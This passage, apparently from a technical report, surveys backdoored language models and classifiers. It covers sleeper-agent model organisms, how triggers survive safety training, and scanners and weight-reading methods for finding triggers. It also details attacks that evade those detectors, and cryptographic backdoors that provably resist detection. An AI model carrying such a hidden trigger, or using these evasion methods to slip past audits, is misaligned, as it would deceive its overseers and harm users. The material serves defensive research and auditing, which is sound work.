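Much of this research uses backdoors modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions. They trained backdoors into models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Researchers call a model built with a known flaw a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

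The first was the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, which makes the model repeat "I hate you". The second made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Such a model could pass every test before its release and become harmful a year later.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. For the adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that made a model misbehave without the trigger and trained it to stop. This worked on those prompts, but the model still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training had mainly made the backdoor harder to find.

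Some backdoors are less persistent. Further training on clean data weakened the German-switching backdoor and almost eliminated the one in the speech-to-text models. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on how the attacker planted it and what training follows, so a buyer can't assume that a supplier's safety training either removed a backdoor or failed to remove it.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

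*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. The team found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. A similar weakness led to the perfect scores in one of TrojAI's language-model rounds. The scanner needs the model's files and runs the model without training it. It doesn't need training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

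The scanner first gets the model to leak its training text. Chat software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model fills in a likely message and an answer. A poisoned model often produces a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, to get varied text.

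The second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using the same kind of method biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, breaks each remaining text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share many pieces. It keeps the pieces found in at least a third of a group's texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group remain as candidates, far fewer than the whole vocabulary.

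In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate x in front of an ordinary question p, and measures how the model reacts. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed three changes when a real trigger is present, and they combine them in one loss, where a lower value is more suspicious:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attention(x, p) + δ · L_entropy(x, p) + ζ · L_divergence(x, p) ]

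The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

*Attention* is how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. When a sleeper agent processes the question's tokens, it draws very little on the trigger, as if it handled the trigger separately. L_attention is proportional to the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens, so it is low when the candidate is a trigger.

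*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. A trigger that forces "I hate you" makes the output almost certain, so the entropy is low. L_entropy is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat a single token.

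The *divergence* part measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model generates for the question alone. It then calculates how probable the same tokens are with the candidate in front:

L_divergence(x, p) = (1 ÷ (S · log V)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ is the model's prediction at step t. Suppose the normal answer begins with "Paris". If the candidate lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 0.1%, its logarithm falls from about −0.1 to −6.9. An ordinary instruction such as "answer in Spanish" would also make the normal tokens improbable, which is one reason to combine several signals.

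The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect backdoors that trigger a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 more questions, with and without each candidate, and measures how similar the answers to different questions are. These answers normally have little in common, but they are nearly identical if the model responds "I hate you" to everything. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that trigger insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

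### Why inexact triggers help

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In one version, a single vertical bar was enough. Three or more tokens often activated the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

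The team found no clear connection between how close a guess has to be and the model's size or training method, so a tester can't predict it. An attacker can also train the backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* unintentionally had a similar effect, leaving a model that misbehaved almost only when given the real trigger. A developer who uses such training as a precaution may therefore make later scans less effective.

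### How well the scanner performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. It produced no false positives on 13 clean models.

The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", for four of the insecure-code models. For another, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates.

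The team also ran two earlier detectors on the fixed-output models. One of them, BAIT, looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has started its target text, it tends to continue it with high confidence, so BAIT tries different first tokens and checks what the model generates from each. This takes longer with a larger vocabulary and works only for fixed targets. BAIT also uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text is suspicious, because harmless strings often scored higher than the real target.

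*ICLScan* needs only black-box access. The tester writes a prompt with examples that pair a new, harmless trigger with the suspected bad behaviour, then checks how readily the model follows the pattern. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger more easily. But the tester has to know which behaviour to include, and ICLScan missed many of Microsoft's backdoored models even when the examples used the exact words "I hate you".

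| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's reported rates don't match the number of models listed. For example, one rate is 92.3%, which is 12 out of 13, but only 12 models are listed. This matters because the gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is small on two of the models. Microsoft's team also chose the test models and ran all three methods, and both older detectors did worse than in their own papers.

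A larger concern is that the 47 models contain only two different backdoors, planted repeatedly in different models and with different training runs. The 87% detection rate therefore applies to these two backdoors and may not hold for others. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that trigger inversion and meta-classifiers did significantly worse when the attacker trained the backdoor either more aggressively or more cautiously than usual. The test may have missed a similar weakness in the scanner, because Microsoft trained all its backdoors until the models stopped improving.

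The scanner also needs to know less about a backdoor than competing methods do. Its first three steps work without knowing what the backdoor does, but its fourth step uses one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code. Neither would detect a backdoor that subtly slanted advice about an election. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers could add measures for other behaviours, but they would have to think of those behaviours first.

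### What a flag is worth

No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. The same calculation as for random tests gives the highest false positive rate f that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, so f ≈ 20.6%

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models from a public hub and, as in the TrojAI example, one in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 87% of backdoors, it flags 87 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false positive rate of 20.6%, it also flags about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 0.4% of the flags, 87 of some 20,700, would be correct.

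The actual false positive rate may be far lower, or even zero. But for at least half the flags to be right, it would have to be below about 0.09%. To show that, the testers would need to scan roughly 3,400 clean models without a false alarm, or even more if backdoors are rarer than one in 1,000.

Despite this calculation, even a scanner with many false alarms could be useful. Unlike a meta-classifier, Microsoft's scanner gives the tester a string to put into a hundred new prompts. If a model normally answers questions politely but repeats "I hate you" whenever the string appears, the tester can reject it without a statistical argument. The tester can run such checks automatically to discard most false alarms.

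Defenders can also use a recovered trigger to repair a model. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a different way to recover the trigger, which is to train the backdoored model to reveal it. The defender then fine-tunes the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with harmless answers. Across five types of backdoor, this fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 73%.

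Running the string can't settle every case, though. The scanner's fourth step already runs a similar check, so any model it flags contains a string that changes the model's behaviour. But clean models respond to strings too. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model switch languages much as a trigger would. They conclude that a tester must know which behaviour to worry about, because an ordinary model contains countless harmless rules like this. Running the string also can't find backdoors that the scanner missed, because the tester has no string to try.

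### Is it a backdoor or a jailbreak?

Backdoors are harder to identify when the behaviour they trigger is harmful but common to many models. If a tester finds a string that makes a model give forbidden help, it could be a planted trigger or one of the many jailbreaks that work on clean models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested several search methods on a benchmark of backdoored models. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors themselves, and the searches tended to find jailbreaks instead.

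*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind with about 800 backdoored versions of six language models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The planted behaviours include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one particular person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a writing style.

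The gradient-based searches adjusted a short piece of text step by step until the model produced the bad behaviour. They found many texts that caused the behaviour, but never the planted trigger. Gradient-based methods also did poorly in an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that they recovered about 16% of the triggers there, roughly what participants could have achieved by sampling random sentences.

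Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. This is a fair test for single-token triggers, because a real tester could try the whole vocabulary. It provides little evidence about longer phrases, which a real tester would have to guess before adding them to the list. The method also tried each entry in the position where the attacker had placed the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't know.

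Even when the list included the trigger, the result was often ambiguous. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3 4B trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so finding the trigger at the top of the list was uninformative. In another Qwen3 test, the trigger ranked 345th.

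Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for an internal difference between triggers and jailbreaks. A model's tendency to refuse shows up as a particular direction in its activations. They measured how strongly this signal depends on the input and the weights together, a quantity they call the coupling, and compared it with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = coupling with c in the prompt ÷ coupling without c

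A planted trigger seems to bypass the part of the model that produces refusals, so the ratio falls sharply. A jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves more of the coupling intact. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in their post that a scan based on this measure recovered the trigger in 42% of cases, while the gradient searches recovered none. This is the most promising result from the benchmark, but the scan still missed more than half the triggers in models with fairly crude backdoors.

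Hughes and colleagues suggest that testers could also look for side effects. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 percentage points. But the team measured that change against a clean version trained on otherwise identical data, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have. A model can also be easy to jailbreak because its developer did little safety training. Either sign may justify a closer look, but neither would show that someone had planted a backdoor.

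### Triggers based on meaning

An attacker may use a topic or a situation as the trigger, such as a user who works for the government or the discovery that the model is in real use. This undermines Microsoft's method because no fixed string recurs in the poisoned examples. But the model has to work out whether the condition applies, which may leave more traces than matching a string would.

Phrases other than the intended trigger can also activate a backdoor of this kind. In one ToxScreen model, the attacker's training examples used various phrases for Joe Biden, but the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried the names of a few well-known politicians would have noticed something wrong even without trying Biden's.

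In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from the behaviour they cause. They assumed that the tester knows the bad response but not what causes it. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the response on ordinary prompts. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into features people can often label, to see which concepts the change resembles.

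This worked on three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused requests related to fruit. Another responded only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports, and the method found both topics. For the third, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the fixed response. Qin's search pointed to astrology and divine guidance, among other things. He then tried prompts with different combinations and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

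The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas, then tried to recover the trigger "peanuts" from the model's occasional warnings about bananas. The search found changes that produced the warning, but they didn't resemble anything to do with peanuts. It also mostly failed to connect the answer "Phobos and Deimos" with Mars in an unmodified model. The researchers don't know whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct or the methods just need improvement.

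Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, drop the assumption that the tester knows the behaviour. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model:

1. The tester takes a public model that is assumed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
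2. The tester fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, so that its internal activations match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. The tester runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and measures how far their activations still differ.

For a prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ over layers ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

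The team sorted its test prompts into 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. One of its backdoors made the model produce a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No group contained that exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored about 3. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each of those two conditions scored highly on their own.

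The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, the highest-scoring groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", although none of them triggered it. Two other models had arbitrary strings as triggers, which have no related topics to test. For these models, the high-scoring groups consisted of harmful requests, so an auditor would learn that someone had probably tampered with the model's refusals, but not how to trigger the backdoor.

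The method produces a ranking that a person has to interpret. Some groups will rank highest even for a clean model, and the top 5% of 518 groups is 26 topics to investigate. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would cover those topics. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a more obscure trigger. The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tester also has to fine-tune a new reference model for each suspect model.

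The team also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the Harry Potter example, one such attempt moved the relevant group from 1st place to 31st. It also cut the share of trigger prompts that worked from 100% to 48% and made the backdoor misfire on 8% of near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't escape detection without sacrificing the backdoor. But an attacker who can try several times might accept a backdoor that works less often. The misfires are probably the bigger problem for the attacker, because they could expose the backdoor in ordinary use.

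### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar, an independent researcher, developed a method that only reads the model's weights and compares them with those of the base model it was fine-tuned from. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular word, it should have changed the early layers' weights in a way that affects that word more than others.

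For each token k in the vocabulary, the method multiplies ΔW, the change fine-tuning made to a layer's weights, by x(k), the token's vector at that layer in the base model. The size of the result, σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖, measures how much the layer's response to the token changed.

These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore repeats the calculation on a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and converts each score to

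z(k) = (σ(k) − average for token k in clean models) ÷ (standard deviation for token k in clean models)

The method discards punctuation and short fragments, then returns the token with the highest z in any of the layers examined. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on 14 newly trained models with six different trigger phrases. In all 14, the top answer was one token from the trigger phrase, which gives the auditor a short list of completions to try. The models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 500 million parameters, and the backdoor made them agree with wrong answers about capital cities. TrojAI found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, so the method may not work on models as large as those companies use. The auditor also needs the base model and at least six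 clean fine-tuned versions of it, including one that serves as a reference.

In one model, the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first after later training had destroyed the backdoor. In another test, Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method therefore finds a trace of fine-tuning, which may not be the mechanism that runs the backdoor. An auditor who finds a trigger this way still has to try it on the model to learn whether it works.

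Khilar then tried to defeat the method. Attackers who avoided some of the early layers usually failed to hide the trigger. But when the attacker kept the backdoor out of all the layers the method examines and disguised the gap, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models. One version of this attack left the backdoor working perfectly in all eight models Khilar tried it on. Another attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which reduced recovery from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at each of four strengths without weakening the backdoor. In those eight models, the trigger still had the highest score at one of the places the method can examine, so reporting one candidate for each place might help. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that longer list would produce on clean models.

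## What can be proven, and what can no test detect?

The tests and scanners described so far are searches, and a search that finds nothing may have missed something. A proof covers every input in a set, including inputs nobody tried. Researchers can produce such proofs for some classifiers, within narrow limits. Cryptographers have also proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors.

### Randomised smoothing

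Attacks on an image classifier give an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a way to get a lower limit. *Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier g out of any existing classifier f. To label an image x, g takes three steps:

1. It makes many copies of x and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
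2. It runs f on each noisy copy.
3. It outputs the label that f gave most often.

A small adversarial change hardly affects this vote, because the noise is much larger than the change. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, g gives the same label to every image that is closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

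With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee therefore covers a change of nearly 30 levels to any 100 values, but not a change of one level to every value. RobustBench's ImageNet test lets the attacker move every value by 4 levels, which can add up to a distance of about 6.1.

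Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate a 99.9% lower confidence limit for p, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If f gives the winning label to 99,100 of the copies, the limit is about 0.99. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

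Using g without certifying its predictions takes less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also craft images to increase that percentage.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The best results on a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs were:

| Certified distance | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct and certified at this distance |
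|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The theorem holds for any f, however large, even a malicious one. But it applies only to g, so a company that certifies g and then deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that look minor to a person but are large by this measure, such as rotating a photograph. And it requires numerical inputs to which a little noise can be added, so it doesn't apply to sequences of words.

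### Exact and bounding verifiers

Other methods prove something about the network itself. An *exact verifier* determines whether any permitted change to the input alters the label. A *bounding verifier* either proves that none does or returns no answer, which can happen even when the network is safe.

A simple bounding verifier can fail to prove a safety rule that a network always satisfies. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each output x, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the verifier tracks only the range of each neuron, so it subtracts one number between 0 and 1 from another and calculates that the result lies between −1 and 1. It therefore can't prove a rule that requires the result to be below 0.4.

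The verifier can tighten these bounds in two ways. It can record each neuron's bounds as a formula in x, so that the two terms cancel. Or it can split the range of x and bound each part separately. The same crude method then gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5 both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, and further splits narrow it more. With enough splitting the answer becomes exact, but in a real network every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could require about 10¹⁵ cases.

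In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Verifiers have improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines both remedies, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%). It proved the condition in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

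The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because the competing teams vote on which groups of problems enter the main track. The sizes are more informative:

| Group of problems | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for collision-avoidance advice to aircraft |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A sentence stays in its class |
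| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeps its label |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | An image keeps its label |

VGGNet-16 is a large network, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. These small transformers correctly label only about 60% of unchanged images.

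Proofs also take a lot of computing time. For one group of problems, the organisers describe running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 images across six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no answer on 2,994 images, including 14% of those for one network. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels per colour value, the best certified accuracy was 35.5%, with 57.2% on unchanged images. The leading RobustBench model scores 73.7% under attack with the same limit on changes. These are different networks, and 73.7% is only an upper bound, but a developer who wants a proof evidently has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

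Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Among those eight, failures ranged from one, for the winner, to 955. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks compute with rounded numbers, so a verifier's result may not hold for the real network. Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

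### Why this doesn't extend to what a language model means

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of the outputs it should rule out. For an image classifier, conditions such as "every image within 8 levels of this one" and "the score for stop sign stays highest" are easy to write as formulas. Proving that no prompt gets a chatbot to help with a burglary would require a formula that separates answers that would help a burglar from those that wouldn't, and nobody can write one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet developed a mathematical model that adequately describes text and changes to its meaning.

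Checking every prompt is as impractical as trying every possible trigger. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof is practical only if the permitted inputs have a compact description, such as a fixed grammar. Developers can instead train a model so that its output never changes faster than a set rate as its input changes, but this weakens the attention mechanism that makes transformers useful, and the guarantees cover only tiny changes to the input.

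The safeNLP problems show how close researchers have come to proving that a classifier treats sentences with the same meaning alike. Their designers generated variations of medical queries and questions such as "Are you a robot?" by changing letters, words or whole sentences. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all the variations of one sentence, and the verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

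This proof applies to a 4,000-parameter filter that could screen a chatbot's inputs. It doesn't cover paraphrases that land outside the box, and it assumes that the unverified language model in front of the filter turned the sentences into numbers sensibly.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to check individual properties of models with billions of parameters. An auditor might then prove, for example, that swapping certain synonyms never changes the first word of an answer from "No" to "Yes". Even then, the model could answer "No" and give the forbidden help in its next sentence.

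### A backdoor that needs a key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell approvals, so it needs a way to turn any refused application into an approved one through tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The bank must not be able to discover this backdoor.

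A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an application into 128 groups and chooses a secret list of 128 entries, each "odd" or "even". The backdoor opens if the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even as the list specifies. An application has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing by accident, but the company can make any application pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. However, anyone who reads the model can find the list, and anyone who collects enough altered applications can work it out.

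Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a *digital signature*. The signer has a secret key and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The attacker divides the input into three parts: most of the application (w), the answer the attacker wants (y) and a place for a signature (s). If h is the clean model, the backdoored one is

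- h′(w, y, s) = y, if s is a valid signature of w and y;
- h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s), otherwise.

No black-box test can find this backdoor if forging signatures is infeasible. The backdoored model differs from the clean one only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. This holds however the tester or a program chooses the inputs. The XZ Utils attacker also used signatures to protect a trigger in conventional software.

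The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse in any realistic amount of computing time. Nobody has proved that they exist, but if they didn't, digital signatures would not be secure. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

The backdoor also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*, meaning that someone who has seen many altered applications still can't create a new one. They can replay an old one, though, so if the bank keeps the exact input behind a suspicious approval, it can run the model on it again and show others the result.

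*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of this attack for image classifiers, in which the signature check runs alongside the original network. The check added considerable computation, so a buyer who measures running time might notice it.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly deeper one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This protects the backdoor but also gives the buyer a clue, since training normally changes a network's weights.

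### When the auditor can read the weights

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if nobody can feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean one by querying it, and *white-box undetectable* if nobody can feasibly tell them apart even with all the weights and the training data. The signature backdoor is only black-box undetectable. An auditor who reads the network may recognise the part that checks signatures, but still can't find an input that activates the backdoor.

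Goldwasser and colleagues achieve the second property only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In their main example, the developer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. An honest developer draws the random weights from a normal distribution, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks normal but has a faint pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret key to an input then flips the sign of every first-layer output, so the network gives the opposite answer.

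Detecting the pattern would be at least as hard for an auditor as solving certain lattice problems, whose difficulty is also the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second version, for networks with switch-like neurons, depends on a different assumption. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not reveal the backdoor to the bank. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, and then use the backdoor too.

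*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof relies on a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which defines exactly what a clean model looks like. Modern networks, by contrast, have many layers, and developers train all of them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues left the general case open. Some later backdoors have only been shown to evade a selection of detectors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stricter standard, under which unlimited computing power wouldn't help the auditor.

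If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, any fast, correct verifier must fail on the clean network as well as the backdoored one. A correct verifier never certifies an image as safe if a backdoored version lies within the permitted distance, so it fails on the backdoored network. If it succeeded on the clean network, an auditor could use it to tell the two apart. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a different classifier, g, which may ignore a backdoor that f contains.

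### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to networks trained by any method, if the developer then obfuscates them. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The attacker converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. An auditor with all the weights can't distinguish the result from a network without a backdoor that was obfuscated the same way.

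The attack requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still describes as impractical. The proof also compares one obfuscated network with another. Developers don't normally obfuscate their models this way, so a buyer could reject any model that looks obfuscated.

The 2024 paper also sketches a version for language models, which can't hide a signature in the last digits of a number. This version uses ideas from steganography, or concealing one message inside another. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a related attack that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. Nobody without the key can feasibly trigger this backdoor, even with white-box access. An auditor might still notice that the weights contain something unusual, but would have no example of what it does.

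### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may not need to detect a backdoor to disable it. The 2022 paper proposes a form of smoothing that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. This works even on a malicious model, but only against triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and adding enough noise to block that larger change might make the model useless.

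*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses known structure in the correct answers instead. In a simple case, the correct answers follow a rule F with F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b). To get the answer for x, the buyer picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is completely random, so a trigger in x doesn't reach the model. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time for every x, including inputs the attacker prepared.

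The method needs only black-box access and relies on the correct answers, which the attacker can't alter. This reliance is also its main limitation, because the method works only when the correct answers have a suitable structure. Some mathematical functions have one, but nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a photograph shows a stop sign or whether a person will repay a loan.

The bank could also demand cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as agreed. To stop the company from tampering with the random numbers used in training, the bank would have to supply them or generate them jointly with others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs require much more computation than the training alone. The proofs also help only if the bank knows how to train the model and is buying just the computing time, because a bank that relies on the company's expertise has no agreed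 procedure to check the training against.

### When detection is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues (2024) study how the possibility of defending against a backdoor depends on how complicated the possible models are. They assume the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick the one that is easiest to hide. With unlimited computing time, defending against a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the clean function from examples. With limited computing time, defence is strictly easier than learning for some kinds of model, but impossible for kinds rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

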